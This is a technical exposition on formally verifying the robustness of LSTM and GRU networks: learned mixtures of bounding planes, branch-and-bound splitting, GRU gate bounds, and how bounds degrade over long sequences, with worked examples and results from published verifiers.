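Sixteen rectangles usually took about two and a half times as long as four. For the three-layer network at ε = 0.005, the time rose from 28 to 72 seconds, although every division certified 99% of the images. The timings for the two-layer network, which show a smaller increase, from 19 to 38 seconds, are unreliable. Its six running times for sixteen rectangles are identical, to the hundredth of a second, to those listed for four rectangles on the network with 128 units.

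## Choosing planes and splitting intervals for the property to be proved

In the one-cell LSTM example, two lower planes for h₂ had the same average gap, but only one led to a proof. Prover's second stage therefore fits several planes for each bound and uses the margin to decide how to mix them. If the best mixture still fails, a verifier can split a neuron's interval in two and prove the property separately on each part.

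### Five candidate planes for each bound

For each gate product, Prover cuts the rectangle into two triangles along each diagonal, which gives four triangles. It then solves five LPs for the lower bound and five for the upper bound. In each set of five, one LP measures the gap at points from the whole rectangle, and each of the other four uses points from one triangle. Every candidate plane must still be valid on the whole rectangle. An LSTM with 32 units and four time steps has 384 gate products, so it needs 3,840 LPs, compared with 768 if Prover solved one LP per bound.

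The LPs for different triangles can produce planes with different tilts. The two tied planes for h₂ meet along a diagonal of the rectangle. Cutting along that diagonal gives one triangle where the flatter plane is better and one where the steeper plane is better. The centres of the other two triangles are on the diagonal, so the random samples determine which plane the LP produces, as they do for the whole rectangle. In the example, Ryou and colleagues obtained the flatter plane, 0.04·o₂ + 0.46·c₂ + 0.01, from three of the LPs and the steeper one, 0.13·o₂ + 0.63·c₂ − 0.17, from the other two.

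They found that four triangles worked best among the divisions they tried, although Lin and colleagues later certified more inputs with rectangular parts.

### Learning the weights

Let P₀ to P₄ be the five lower planes for a gate product f. Prover replaces them with a weighted average,

P = λ₀P₀ + λ₁P₁ + λ₂P₂ + λ₃P₃ + λ₄P₄,

in which the weights add up to 1. If no weight is negative, multiplying Pₖ ≤ f by λₖ preserves the inequality, and adding up the five results gives

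P ≤ (λ₀ + λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + λ₄)·f = f.

A negative weight would reverse one of the inequalities, and the average could then cross the surface. For example, the weights −1 for the flatter plane and 2 for the steeper one also add up to 1, but they give the plane 0.22·o₂ + 0.80·c₂ − 0.35. At o₂ = 1.6, c₂ = 0.831, the height of this plane is 0.667, while the product is 0.567.

Prover avoids this by computing the weights from five unrestricted numbers μ₀ to μ₄ with the softmax function,

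λₖ = exp(μₖ) / (exp(μ₀) + … + exp(μ₄)),

which always gives positive weights that add up to 1. Each gate product has one set of weights for its lower bound and another for its upper bound. Gradient steps can then change the μ values freely, and every setting gives a sound proof attempt. α-CROWN's adjustable ReLU slopes work the same way.

The search starts from random values of μ between −1 and 1. At each step, back-substitution gives a linear lower bound on the margin, and the verifier finds the input where this bound is lowest. The search then gives more weight to lower planes that are high at that input. This can move the worst input elsewhere in the perturbation region, which changes which planes are most useful. The search ends as soon as the bound is above zero, or after a fixed number of steps. Prover repeats the search for each competing class because the best weights for one class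 can be poor for another.

Prover fits the candidates once, before the search begins, so the gradient steps don't require solving more LPs. Unlike Prover's, the gradient descent in Ko and colleagues' POPQORN does not take the final margin into account.

The candidate planes limit how tight a bound the search can find. As with α-CROWN's slopes, an LP for the whole network that included all five planes at every gate could give a bound at least as tight with the same rectangles. The search also does not change the rectangles, so it cannot compensate for one that is too wide.

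### The end of the one-cell example

For the lower bound on h₂, Prover learns the weights (0.09, 0.13, 0.34, 0.09, 0.35). The flatter plane appears in positions 0, 1 and 3, so it has a total weight of 0.31, and the steeper plane has the remaining 0.69. Their average is

h₂ ≥ 0.10·o₂ + 0.58·c₂ − 0.11.

Together with improved bounds for the other neurons, this raises the lower bound on h₂ − h₁ from −0.11 in the paper's calculation to +0.01, which proves the property.

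The new plane for h₂ would not be enough by itself. In the table, only this plane changes, and the other neurons keep the paper's original planes. The middle columns give the bound on h₂ − h₁ at each end of the input interval, and Prover can use only the lower of the two.

| Lower plane for h₂ | Bound at x = −1.2 | Bound at x = 1.2 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter plane | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
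| Steeper plane | −0.12 | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| Published weights, 0.31 and 0.69 | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| Equal weights | −0.07 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

Tilting the plane improves the bound at one end and worsens it at the other, so an equal mixture is better here than either plane alone. The published weights are better suited to the improved planes at the other gates, but Ryou and colleagues do not give the weights for those planes. With the planes recomputed earlier for this example, the steeper plane was sufficient on its own. The best weights at one gate therefore depend on the planes at the others, so Prover has to adjust the weights at all the gates together.

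### Results on MNIST

On LSTMs that classify MNIST digits, Ryou and colleagues certified 89% of images at ε = 0.013 with learned weights, compared with 39% with single planes. At ε = 0.01, on a network with four time steps and three layers, learned weights raised the certified share from 65% to 95%.

Learned weights helped much less on a one-layer network with four time steps, where they certified 91% at ε = 0.01, compared with 89% for single planes. On the deeper network, most of the failures with single planes came from the choice of planes, since changing only the mixture was enough to prove the property. Even with learned weights, the share certified for a one-layer network fell from 91% to 63% when the number of time steps increased from four to seven.

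In the timing comparison with POPQORN on ten images, learning the weights raised Prover's average time from 65 to 348 seconds, while POPQORN averaged 2,160. This slowdown of about five times roughly matches the increase in the number of LPs, and Prover was still six times faster than POPQORN. Ten images are enough to show a difference this large, but not to measure it accurately.

### Cutting an interval in two

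A verifier can narrow the rectangles by branch and bound. For a neuron x in [l, u], it picks a point p between l and u and tries to prove the property separately for x in [l, p] and x in [p, u]. Every input in the perturbation region falls into at least one of these cases, so two successful proofs cover the whole region.

The earlier one-neuron ReLU example had y = max(0, x), with x in [−1, 2], and the margin

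m = y − 0.5x + 0.25.

Splitting the interval at 0 makes the ReLU relaxation exact on both sides. On the negative side y = 0, so m = −0.5x + 0.25, which is at least 0.25 for every x ≤ 0. But back-substitution continues to the input and then minimises over the whole perturbation region, without the constraint x ≤ 0. If x is itself an input, this gives a minimum of −0.75 at x = 2, so the proof still fails.

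β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound verifier mentioned earlier, corrects this by adding a term to the bound. When x ≤ p, the quantity β(x − p) is zero or negative for every β ≥ 0, so adding it to a lower bound on the margin gives another valid lower bound. With p = 0 and β = 0.5, the example becomes

m ≥ −0.5x + 0.25 + 0.5x = 0.25,

which is exact. On the positive side, subtracting 0.5x from m = 0.5x + 0.25 also gives 0.25. The verifier tunes β by gradient steps, along with the slopes of its lines.

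For a smooth function such as tanh, 0 may be a poor place to split the interval. On [−1, 3], the smallest area that a lower and an upper line can enclose around tanh is 2.58. Splitting at 0 reduces the total over both parts to 1.30, and splitting at 1 reduces it to 0.39. Splitting at 0 leaves a larger area because the whole bend of the curve between 0 and 3 stays in one part.

For a plain product pq, the single cut that leaves the smallest total volume between the lower and upper McCormick planes is at the midpoint of either interval. If p ranges over an interval of length w and q over one of length h, the average gap between the planes is wh/2, and a midpoint cut halves it. The best cut for an LSTM's cell state is harder to calculate, because the cell state enters both a tanh in the current time step and a product in the next, and the best cut for one may not be the best for the other.

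### GenBaB: branch and bound for LSTM gates

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended branch and bound to functions other than ReLU. Its framework, GenBaB, appeared at the TACAS conference in 2025 and is part of α,β-CROWN. GenBaB starts with ordinary linear bounds and splits only if these fail to prove the property. It keeps a pool of unsolved cases, splits one neuron's interval in each case it takes from the pool, and computes new bounds for both halves. A case with a positive bound needs no further work. The proof is complete when the pool is empty, and the verifier gives up if time runs out first.

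GenBaB bounds the sigmoid, the tanh and the multiplication in an LSTM gate separately. For the multiplication, it uses a weighted average of McCormick's two lower planes,

pq ≥ α(p₁q + q₁p − p₁q₁) + (1 − α)(p₂q + q₂p − p₂q₂),

with α between 0 and 1, and does the same for the upper planes. The two lower planes always have the same average gap, so a rule that minimises the gap cannot choose between them. GenBaB tunes α for the final margin instead, much as Prover tunes its weights, but it doesn't have to solve any LPs to obtain the candidates.

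GenBaB chooses where to cut an interval by using a table that it computes in advance. For each interval between −5 and 5, with endpoints spaced in small steps, the table gives the cut that minimises the total area between the lower and upper lines on the two parts. For functions of two variables, it minimises the volume between the planes. If a neuron is an input to several functions, GenBaB adds up their areas or volumes. Computing the table for an LSTM took 761 seconds on one graphics processor, but the same table works for every input to the network. When the table contains no valid cut, GenBaB cuts at the midpoint.

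Choosing which neuron to split is harder, because running a full backward pass for every candidate would take too much computation. During the initial analysis, GenBaB stores linear lower and upper bounds on each neuron in terms of the inputs. To evaluate a possible split, it updates the bounds on the functions that take the neuron as input, carries the margin's expression back only as far as that neuron, and then inserts the stored bounds to estimate the margin on each half. BaBSR, an older rule for ReLU networks, stops at a similar point but discards the remaining linear terms.

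Shi and colleagues tested these choices on feedforward networks for CIFAR-10 with ε = 1/255. They removed images that plain CROWN could certify and images for which an attack succeeded, then kept up to 100 of the rest. The table shows how many of these images each version certified for networks described as 4 × 100.

| Activation | No splitting | BaBSR rule, cuts at the midpoint | GenBaB's rule, cuts at the midpoint | GenBaB's rule and cuts from the table |
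|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 28 | 34 | 57 | 58 |
| Tanh | 25 | 34 | 48 | 49 |
| Sine | 4 | 9 | 56 | 60 |
| GeLU | 44 | 64 | 74 | 82 |

For sigmoid and tanh, nearly all the improvement came from choosing better neurons, and the table of cuts added only one image to each total. This agrees with the tanh example above, where the midpoint is already close to the best cut. The table was more useful for sine and for GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

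Splitting had a much smaller effect on LSTMs. The MNIST network is the seven-step one that was hardest for Prover, with ε = 0.01. The CIFAR-10 networks read each image in four parts, and the easy images are again left out of their tests.

| Network | Prover | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB | Upper limit from an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 steps, 32 units | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 32 units | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
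| CIFAR-10, 4 steps, 64 units | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

On the MNIST network, tuned linear bounds certified 19 more images than Prover, and up to 300 seconds of splitting added only two more. Prover fits its planes to each gate product as a whole, which should give it an advantage at any single gate. But α,β-CROWN can choose the slopes of its sigmoid and tanh lines from a continuous range, whereas Prover can only mix the planes it has computed. The result suggests that this freedom helps more than a closer initial fit, although the two programs also differ in other ways.

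The gain from splitting may be small partly because GenBaB updates only the interval of the neuron it splits. This makes each case much faster to solve, but in an LSTM it means that a cut at the first time step leaves the rectangles at every later step as wide as before. Shi and colleagues do not test this explanation, but they report that splitting achieved little on two of their feedforward networks for MNIST, which they attribute to initial bounds that were too loose.

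Their comparison also covers another branching verifier for sigmoid networks, which reportedly certified 96 of 100 images on one MNIST network. An attack showed that at most 92 of them could be robust, so Shi and colleagues conclude that the reported result cannot be entirely valid.

### Splitting the most influential neurons

Lin and Hong designed their 2026 method specifically for recurrent networks. It uses POPQORN's linear bounds and starts splitting intervals when these fail to prove the property. After each split, it recomputes the intervals at all later time steps, so a split at an early step can tighten the intervals for the rest of the sequence. Each case takes longer to solve than in GenBaB, so the method can make only a few splits.

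To choose which neurons to split, the method gives each neuron an attribution score, which estimates how much it contributes to the score of the correct class. It computes these attributions with a version of SHAP, a standard attribution technique, that averages gradients over randomly perturbed inputs. The method discards neurons whose intervals do not contain 0, keeps the five with the highest attributions, and splits them in order of time. In the experiments, it could make at most 31 cuts, the number needed to split every case on all five neurons (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16).

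Lin and Hong illustrate the procedure with a network of two time steps. At first, the correct class has a lower bound of 0.18 and the strongest competing class has an upper bound of 0.21, so the proof fails. The intervals of two neurons contain 0, and the neuron at the first step has the higher attribution. Splitting its interval, [−0.04, 0.09], at 0 raises the lower bound to 0.23 and reduces the upper bound to 0.19 on the positive side. On the negative side, the bounds become 0.27 and 0.17. The proof now succeeds on both sides, so the second neuron's interval doesn't need to be split.

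An attribution does not measure how loose a neuron's bounds are, so it can be high for a neuron that matters a great deal to the class score but has bounds so tight that splitting it gains nothing. GenBaB's rule instead estimates the new margin directly. Lin and Hong measured how long the attributions take to compute, but not whether they select better neurons than a simpler rule would.

Splitting only intervals that contain 0 suits ReLU, because its linear bounds are already exact on any other interval. When the activation is smooth, this rule can exclude neurons whose bounds are looser than those of the neurons it allows. For example, the best lines above and below tanh enclose an area of 1.06 on [0.1, 3] and only 0.22 on [−1, 1], but the rule allows only the second interval to be split.

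For smooth functions, Lin and Hong place the cut where it minimises the total area on the two parts, the same criterion GenBaB uses for its table. They argue that such a cut can never make the bounds looser, because the search includes both ends of the interval, where a cut would leave the bounds unchanged. This is true of the area but not necessarily of the margin, since lines with a smaller area can still be worse at the input that determines whether the proof succeeds.

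Their main tests used plain recurrent networks and the first 50 inputs of each dataset. For each input, they raised ε from 0.005 in steps of 0.001 until the bounds failed without splitting, and then tried splitting at that ε. On CIFAR-10 with 64 units and eight time steps, splitting verified 32 of these failed inputs for a ReLU network and 30 for a tanh network. With 32 time steps, the numbers fell to 12 and 4.

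The LSTM experiments used small networks for MNIST. In each cell of the table, the first number is the count of inputs, out of 50, that splitting recovered, and the second is the count that had failed at some ε up to 0.1.

| Time steps | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 44 | 22 of 40 | 23 of 27 | 14 of 16 |
| 2 | 19 of 50 | 38 of 49 | 32 of 43 | 23 of 34 |
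| 4 | 24 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| 7 | 11 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

Splitting recovered between 8 and 38 inputs on each network. An input counts as recovered if splitting proves the property at the first ε where the plain bounds fail, so a recovery may extend the certified radius by only 0.001. The counts therefore do not measure the increase in the certified share at a fixed radius. The experiments also limit the Euclidean length of the change at each time step, rather than the change in each coordinate, and the 50 inputs include some that the network misclassifies. For these reasons, the results cannot be compared directly with those of Prover or GenBaB.

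Some of the failures might not have required splitting. Like POPQORN, the method bounds each class score separately instead of bounding the difference between them. Its formulas also lack the β term described above, so it still minimises over the whole perturbation region for each half. Bounding the difference or adding the β term might let the method verify some of the failed inputs with fewer splits.

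### Cost and completeness

Prover's learned weights multiply the running time by a roughly constant factor, but splitting can increase it exponentially. A seven-step LSTM with 32 units has 1,120 gate pre-activations and cell states whose intervals a verifier could split. Splitting each interval once would produce 2^1120 cases. Practical verifiers rely on proving most cases after a few splits, and they set a limit, which was 300 seconds per input for GenBaB in these experiments.

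| Method | What it adjusts | Bounds on later neurons after a cut | Limit on the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover | weights of five planes per bound | no cuts | fixed number of gradient steps |
| GenBaB | lines, planes and cuts | kept, except for the split neuron | 300 seconds |
| Lin and Hong | cuts | recomputed at every later step | 31 cuts |

Prover is incomplete however long it runs, because even the best mixture of its five planes may be too loose to prove a true property. Branch and bound can be complete for a ReLU network, since splitting every unstable ReLU leaves cases in which the network is linear, and the verifier can solve each of them exactly. Lin and Hong describe their method as sound but incomplete. Even without its limit on cuts, it could fail to prove a true property of a ReLU network, as in the one-neuron example without the β term.

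For an LSTM, no finite number of splits makes the bounds exact, because sigmoid, tanh and the products remain curved on every part, but the errors shrink as the parts get smaller. If the true margin is positive on the whole perturbation region, fine enough splits can in principle prove it, provided that the verifier enforces the limits of each part. The number of splits needed depends on how close the margin comes to zero, which is unknown until the proof succeeds. If the property is false, splitting alone never ends, and the verifier needs an attack to find a counterexample.

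## Bounding the gated recurrent unit

The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues introduced in 2014, is simpler than the LSTM, with one state vector instead of two and two gates instead of three. Its gates also multiply quantities that vary with the input, but a verifier can bound these products with the same planes it uses for an LSTM.

### The GRU cell

At step t, the cell computes two weighted sums from the current input xₜ and the previous state hₜ₋₁:

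zₜ = W_z·(xₜ, hₜ₋₁) + b_z
rₜ = W_r·(xₜ, hₜ₋₁) + b_r

The reset gate σ(rₜ) sets how much the old state contributes to a candidate for the new one, tanh(nₜ). Two versions of nₜ are in common use. In one, the reset gate scales the old state before the weight matrix U_n multiplies it:

nₜ = W_n·xₜ + U_n·(σ(rₜ)·hₜ₋₁) + b_n.

In the other, the gate scales the result of that multiplication:

nₜ = W_n·xₜ + σ(rₜ)·(U_n·hₜ₋₁ + c_n) + b_n.

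The update gate σ(zₜ) then mixes the candidate with the old state:

hₜ = (1 − σ(zₜ))·tanh(nₜ) + σ(zₜ)·hₜ₋₁.

If one entry of the old state is 0.5, the candidate is −0.4 and the update gate is 0.75, the new entry is 0.25·(−0.4) + 0.75·0.5 = 0.275.

*On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (2020) uses the first version of nₜ, though it calls the reset gate a forget gate. The PyTorch library uses the second. The two versions are different functions. For example, suppose the old state is (0.5, −0.5), the reset gates are 0.9 and 0.1, and the first row of U_n is (1, 1). The old state then contributes 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40 to the first entry of nₜ in the first version, and 0.9·(0.5 − 0.5) = 0 in the second. A verifier must therefore use the version the network was trained with.

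Some descriptions also swap the roles of σ(z) and 1 − σ(z), as *Lightweight Gated Recurrent Unit Variants for Real-Time Channel Prediction* (2026) does. The swap only changes the sign of z.

### Reusing the LSTM's planes

The factor 1 − σ(z) looks new, but the sigmoid is symmetric, so 1 − σ(z) = σ(−z). The new state is therefore

hₜ = σ(−zₜ)·tanh(nₜ) + σ(zₜ)·hₜ₋₁,

and every product in the cell has one of the two forms that occur in an LSTM:

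| Product | Form | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset gate, applied before the matrix | σ(x)·y | rₜ | hₜ₋₁ |
| Reset gate, applied after the matrix | σ(x)·y | rₜ | U_n·hₜ₋₁ + c_n |
| Candidate's share of the new state | σ(x)·tanh(y) | −zₜ | nₜ |
| Old state's share of the new state | σ(x)·y | zₜ | hₜ₋₁ |

If z ranges over [l, u], the verifier fits the plane for the candidate's share with x in [−u, −l] and then reverses the sign of the plane's slope in x. Nothing else in the fitting changes. A GRU and an LSTM both have three products per unit and time step, so they need the same number of planes. Two of the GRU's products have the simpler form σ(x)·y, compared with one of the LSTM's.

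The position of the reset gate affects how much precision the verifier loses. For a product of two quantities, the average gap between McCormick's lower and upper planes is half the product of the two widths. Suppose every reset gate has a range of width w and entry j of the old state has one of width wⱼ. If the gate comes before the matrix, the gaps in entry i of nₜ add up to ½w·Σⱼ|Uᵢⱼ|wⱼ. If the gate comes after the matrix, there is only one product, with a gap of ½w times the width of Σⱼ Uᵢⱼhⱼ. This width is never more than Σⱼ|Uᵢⱼ|wⱼ, and back-substitution can show that it is much less if the entries of the old state partly cancel.

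A GRU's state also stays within fixed limits. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the update as a convex combination of the old state and the candidate, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The new state therefore lies between the two. Since the candidate is the output of a tanh, which lies between −1 and 1, a state that starts in [−1, 1] stays there. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) notes that the scale of the state therefore does not depend on time. An LSTM's cell state has no such limit, because the forget and input gates can both be close to 1, which lets the cell state grow by almost 1 at every step.

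A verifier can clip its bounds to [−1, 1] when they become wider than that. DeepPoly's domain invariant does not allow this directly, but RNN-Guard's combination of a zonotope and a box does.

### What separate bounding loses

Fitting separate planes to σ(−z)·tanh(n) and σ(z)·h ignores the fact that the two weights add up to 1. The calculations below, which are not from a published study, show how much this can reduce precision.

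Write n′ for the candidate tanh(n), and suppose that n′ and h both equal 1 while z ranges over [−2, 2]. (The value 1 is a limiting case, since tanh only approaches it.) The new state is then 1 for every z. Both σ(z) and σ(−z) range over [0.119, 0.881], so interval arithmetic gives [0.24, 1.76] for their sum. DeepPoly's lines for the sigmoid do better. The lower lines are

σ(z) ≥ 0.105z + 0.329 and σ(−z) ≥ −0.105z + 0.329.

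When the verifier adds the lower lines for the two weights, z cancels and leaves a lower bound of 0.66. Adding the upper lines gives an upper bound of 1.34. Back-substitution recovers part of the relation between the two weights because their slopes in z have opposite signs. The remaining looseness comes from the gap between the lines and the curve. The lines with the smallest average gap give tighter bounds of [0.95, 1.05].

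Rewriting the update removes the loss completely in this case:

hₜ = n′ + σ(z)·(h − n′).

This difference form has one gate product instead of two, again of the form σ(x)·y. Here h − n′ is 0, so the product is 0 and the new state is exactly 1. In general, the verifier adds h − n′ as an extra neuron and bounds it by back-substitution, as DeepPoly bounds the difference between two class scores.

Another remedy keeps the original sum but treats the gate as a separate neuron, p = σ(z), so the weights are 1 − p and p. The verifier then bounds each multiplication with McCormick's planes, which are linear in p. In the example, the sum is (1 − p) + p = 1, so p cancels before the verifier has to approximate the sigmoid. Writing 1 − σ(z) as σ(−z) lets the verifier use the LSTM's planes but prevents this cancellation.

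The next table compares the methods in four cases, all with z in [−2, 2]. It treats n′ as known, so it leaves out any error from approximating tanh. "Planes in z" are those with the smallest average gap for each gate product. Where planes or pairs of planes tie, the table uses the ones that give the narrowest range.

| Candidate n′ and old state h | True range | Sum, intervals | Sum, planes in z | Sum, planes in p | Difference form, planes in z |
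|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equal to 1 | 1 | [0.24, 1.76] | [0.95, 1.05] | 1 | 1 |
| Equal to each other, anywhere in [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1.76, 1.76] | [−1.34, 1.34] | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| Independent, both in [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] | [−1.76, 1.76] | [−1.34, 1.34] | [−1, 1] | [−1.76, 1.76] |
| n′ in [−1, 1], h = 0 | [−0.88, 0.88] | [−0.88, 0.88] | [−0.88, 0.88] | [−0.88, 0.88] | [−0.88, 0.88] |

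The difference form works best when the candidate and the old state rise and fall together, as in the second row. It then gives hₜ = n′ exactly, which preserves the full dependence on earlier neurons. The planes in p give the right range in that row, but their lower bound is

0.119h + 0.119n′ − 0.762,

which keeps little of that dependence. If a later expression subtracted n′ from the new state, the difference form would show that the result is 0, while this bound would not.

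When the candidate and the old state vary independently, the difference form can be worse. In the third row, h − n′ ranges over [−2, 2], and the bound on the new state extends to −1.76. The sum gives a tighter range because the verifier can choose planes for the two products separately. With McCormick's planes, the average gap is ½w(w_n + w_h) for the sum and ½w·w_d for the difference form, where w is now the width of the update gate's range and w_n, w_h and w_d are the widths of n′, h and h − n′. Since w_d is at most w_n + w_h, the difference form never has the larger average gap, even though its range in the third row is wider.

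Another advantage of the sum, not shown in the table, is that its planes can bound σ(−z)·tanh(n) in one step, whereas the difference form and the planes in p both need separate lines for tanh(n) first. All these bounds are sound, so a verifier could include planes from each form among its candidates and learn from the margin how to mix them, as Prover does with its five planes.

For concrete bounds alone, there is a simple exact formula. Let n′ be at least n₁, h at least h₁, and p in [p₁, p₂]. For a fixed p, the new state is lowest when n′ = n₁ and h = h₁. The resulting expression is linear in p, so its minimum is at one end of the gate's range:

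min( (1 − p₁)n₁ + p₁h₁, (1 − p₂)n₁ + p₂h₁ ).

The upper bound uses the upper ends of n′ and h and takes the maximum. These are the best bounds available from the three intervals, and they give the true range in every row of the table. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) also treats the update as an exact convex combination in its interval version of the GRU cell.

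### What researchers have tested

Published evidence on GRU verification is limited. Ko and colleagues derived the first certified bounds for GRUs as part of POPQORN. Their formula for a class score has the same structure as the one for LSTMs but has no term for an initial cell state. The experiments in the body of the paper use only plain recurrent networks and LSTMs.

Ryou and colleagues state that Prover "can be easily extended" to GRUs. The reduction above supports this for the planes, since Prover's formulas already cover both kinds of product. However, they evaluate only LSTMs, so they do not measure how quickly the bounds loosen in a GRU. Du and colleagues mention GRUs only as a possible extension of Cert-RNN.

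RNN-Guard's tests on film and Yelp reviews included GRUs, but adding a box to the zonotopes raised the GRUs' certified shares by less than half a percentage point. This suggests that the zonotopes' ranges for the GRUs were already about as narrow as the box's, so a limit such as [−1, 1] would rarely have helped either. The comparison covers only two datasets and one network size. It is also weak evidence about planes fitted as in Prover, which don't have to be parallel.

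Xie and Alanwar ran the closest test of DeepPoly-style propagation. They trained two-layer GRUs and LSTMs of width 64 to classify IMDB film reviews, using three random seeds for each architecture. For 20 reviews per network, they changed the embedding of a single word and looked for the largest change, or radius, at which each verifier could still certify the classification. They then compared the radius for a word 64 positions before the end with the radius for the last word.

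Interval arithmetic could not certify even the smallest change to the earlier word in the range of radii searched, on any review. CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the neurons inside the network and linear bounds only for the final backward pass, also failed on every review. Full CROWN, which also computes the inner bounds by backward propagation, certified a radius for the earlier word that was at least a tenth of the last word's on every review. The results were the same for GRUs and LSTMs.

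The failure of CROWN-IBP shows that linear bounds on the gates are not enough if the rectangles over which they are computed come from intervals. Xie and Alanwar's interval cell handles the state update exactly, so bounding the update's two terms separately cannot explain why interval arithmetic failed on the GRUs. The more likely cause is that intervals discard the dependence between neurons at every step, which matters even more for longer inputs.

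CROWN's precise bounds were slow to compute, each taking 160 to 181 seconds on four processor threads. The test also measures something narrower than the certified shares reported for LSTMs. Only one word changes, and Xie and Alanwar describe the setup as a probe of how bounds spread through the network, not as a model of an attack. The test reports radii relative to that of the last word, so it does not show how many reviews a verifier could certify at a fixed ε. It also does not compare CROWN's bounds with planes fitted to whole gate products, or the sum form with the difference form.

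## Long sequences

The LSTMs in the earlier image tests processed at most 14 time steps, while the film reviews in Xie and Alanwar's tests had up to 512 words. The bounds get looser and take longer to compute as sequences get longer. The share of inputs that Prover certified fell from 91% to 63% when the number of steps rose from four to seven, and Lin and Hong's splits recovered fewer inputs on longer sequences.

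### How errors build up

The verifier fits each step's planes on a rectangle set by the previous step's concrete bounds. Loose planes therefore widen the next rectangle, where even the best planes leave a larger gap. With McCormick's planes, doubling both widths quadruples the average gap.

A linear recurrence with one variable doesn't have this problem. For example, if hₜ = 0.8hₜ₋₁ + xₜ, with h starting at 0 and every xₜ in [−ε, ε], the bounds are exact. Their distance from 0 follows rₜ = 0.8rₜ₋₁ + ε and converges to ε/(1 − 0.8) = 5ε. With a coefficient of 1.2, the bounds would grow forever because the state itself could.

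With a gate, the bounds can grow even though the state does not. The following one-unit cell is a constructed example, not one from a published study:

hₜ = σ(zₜ)·hₜ₋₁ + 0.5 + xₜ, with zₜ = 2.4(1 − hₜ₋₁).

Without perturbation, a state of 1 stays at 1, because σ(0)·1 + 0.5 = 1. A small deviation shrinks to about a tenth of its size at each step, since a larger state partly closes the gate. Interval arithmetic treats the gate and the state as independent, so it allows for a large state and an open gate at the same time, and its bound on a small deviation grows by about 10% per step.

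Linear bounds keep the connection between the two. If h is within r of 1, then z is within 2.4r of 0, and on this rectangle

0.25z + 0.5h − e ≤ σ(z)·h ≤ 0.25z + 0.5h + e, where e = 0.6r² + 0.288r³.

Substituting z = 2.4(1 − h) turns 0.25z + 0.5h into 0.6 − 0.1h. The distance from 1 is therefore at most

rₜ = 0.1rₜ₋₁ + 0.6rₜ₋₁² + 0.288rₜ₋₁³ + ε.

The first term is the cell's real response to a small deviation, and the squared and cubed terms come from the gap between the planes. The bounds converge if ε is below about 0.266. Above that value, the gap widens faster than the cell shrinks it. The table gives the ranges that the state and its bounds approach over a long sequence.

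| ε | True range | Linear bounds | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | [0.99, 1.01] | [0.99, 1.01] | [0.52, 2.11] |
| 0.2 | [0.76, 1.20] | [0.72, 1.28] | [0.30, 4.45] |
| 0.3 | [0.62, 1.30] | grow without limit | [0.20, 6.26] |

Linear bounds on a long sequence can be nearly exact at one radius ε and useless at a somewhat larger one. At ε = 0.3, the bounds are more than 1 away from the centre by the thirteenth step, although the true state is never more than 0.38 away. More carefully chosen planes would keep the bounds useful up to a larger ε.

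### The cost of unrolling

DeepPoly's work grows with the cube of the layer width and the square of the number of layers. Each time step adds a fixed number of layers to the unrolled network, so analyzing a cell with n units over T steps takes O(n³T²) operations. Going from 14 to 1,024 steps multiplies the work by about 5,300. Interval arithmetic takes O(n²T) operations, so the same increase multiplies its work by only 73. Stopping back-substitution after K steps reduces DeepPoly's work to O(n³TK), with some loss of precision.

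The computation can grow even faster with exact methods. *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) verifies a ReLU network with 16 hidden units that is meant to keep a pendulum upright. At every step the network reads all its observations so far, so the method adds a new unrolled copy of the network, one step longer than the last, to a mixed-integer linear program. Between one and eight steps, the program grew from 273 variables to 11,130, and the time to check one property rose from 0.06 to 693 seconds. A second way of feeding in the observations needed only 4,970 variables at eight steps and never took more than 32 seconds.

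### Which recurrences intervals can follow

Interval arithmetic takes the same amount of computation at every step, however long the sequence. In November 2026, Xie and Alanwar studied when its bounds stay informative. They distinguish the precision lost within a step from the precision lost between steps. Even if a verifier computes the smallest possible box at every step, the final box can be larger than the smallest box containing the states the network can reach. They call intervals "exact in time" when this extra loss never occurs.

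Given the ranges of aₜ and uₜ, interval bounds add no further error over time for recurrences of the form hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ, applied to each entry of the state separately, if aₜ is never negative and neither coefficient depends on the state. For example, if aₜ ranges over [0.8, 0.9] and uₜ over [0.09, 0.11], the lower end of the state's interval settles at 0.09/(1 − 0.8) = 0.45 and the upper end at 0.11/(1 − 0.9) = 1.1, and the state can come arbitrarily close to both.

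Mamba, a widely used alternative to the transformer, has this form, as does minGRU, a simplified GRU whose gates ignore the previous state. In ten trained models of this class, Xie and Alanwar compared the margin lost in the interval bounds with the loss that the gradient predicts for a tiny perturbation. The ratio hardly changed when the text before a review grew from 256 to 4,096 words, but it was between 508 and 178,000 at every length because the bounds lose precision within each step. Intervals that are exact in time can therefore still be too loose to prove much. At ε = 10^−8, a certificate covering any number of repetitions of the preceding text succeeded on at most 0.5% of reviews for any normally trained model.

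Rotation makes intervals fail completely. Xie and Alanwar adapt a classic example with two state entries:

h₁ ← 0.6(h₁ + h₂) + 0.5x
h₂ ← 0.6(h₂ − h₁) + 0.5x

Each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and shortens it to 85% of its length. An upright box must be larger to contain a rotated one, so the interval radius grows by 20% per step. With ε = 0.01, the true state is never longer than 0.047, but after 50 steps the interval radius is about 227. Disks avoid this problem because a rotated disk is still a disk. DeepPoly would also avoid it if it substituted all the way back, since every operation here is a weighted sum.

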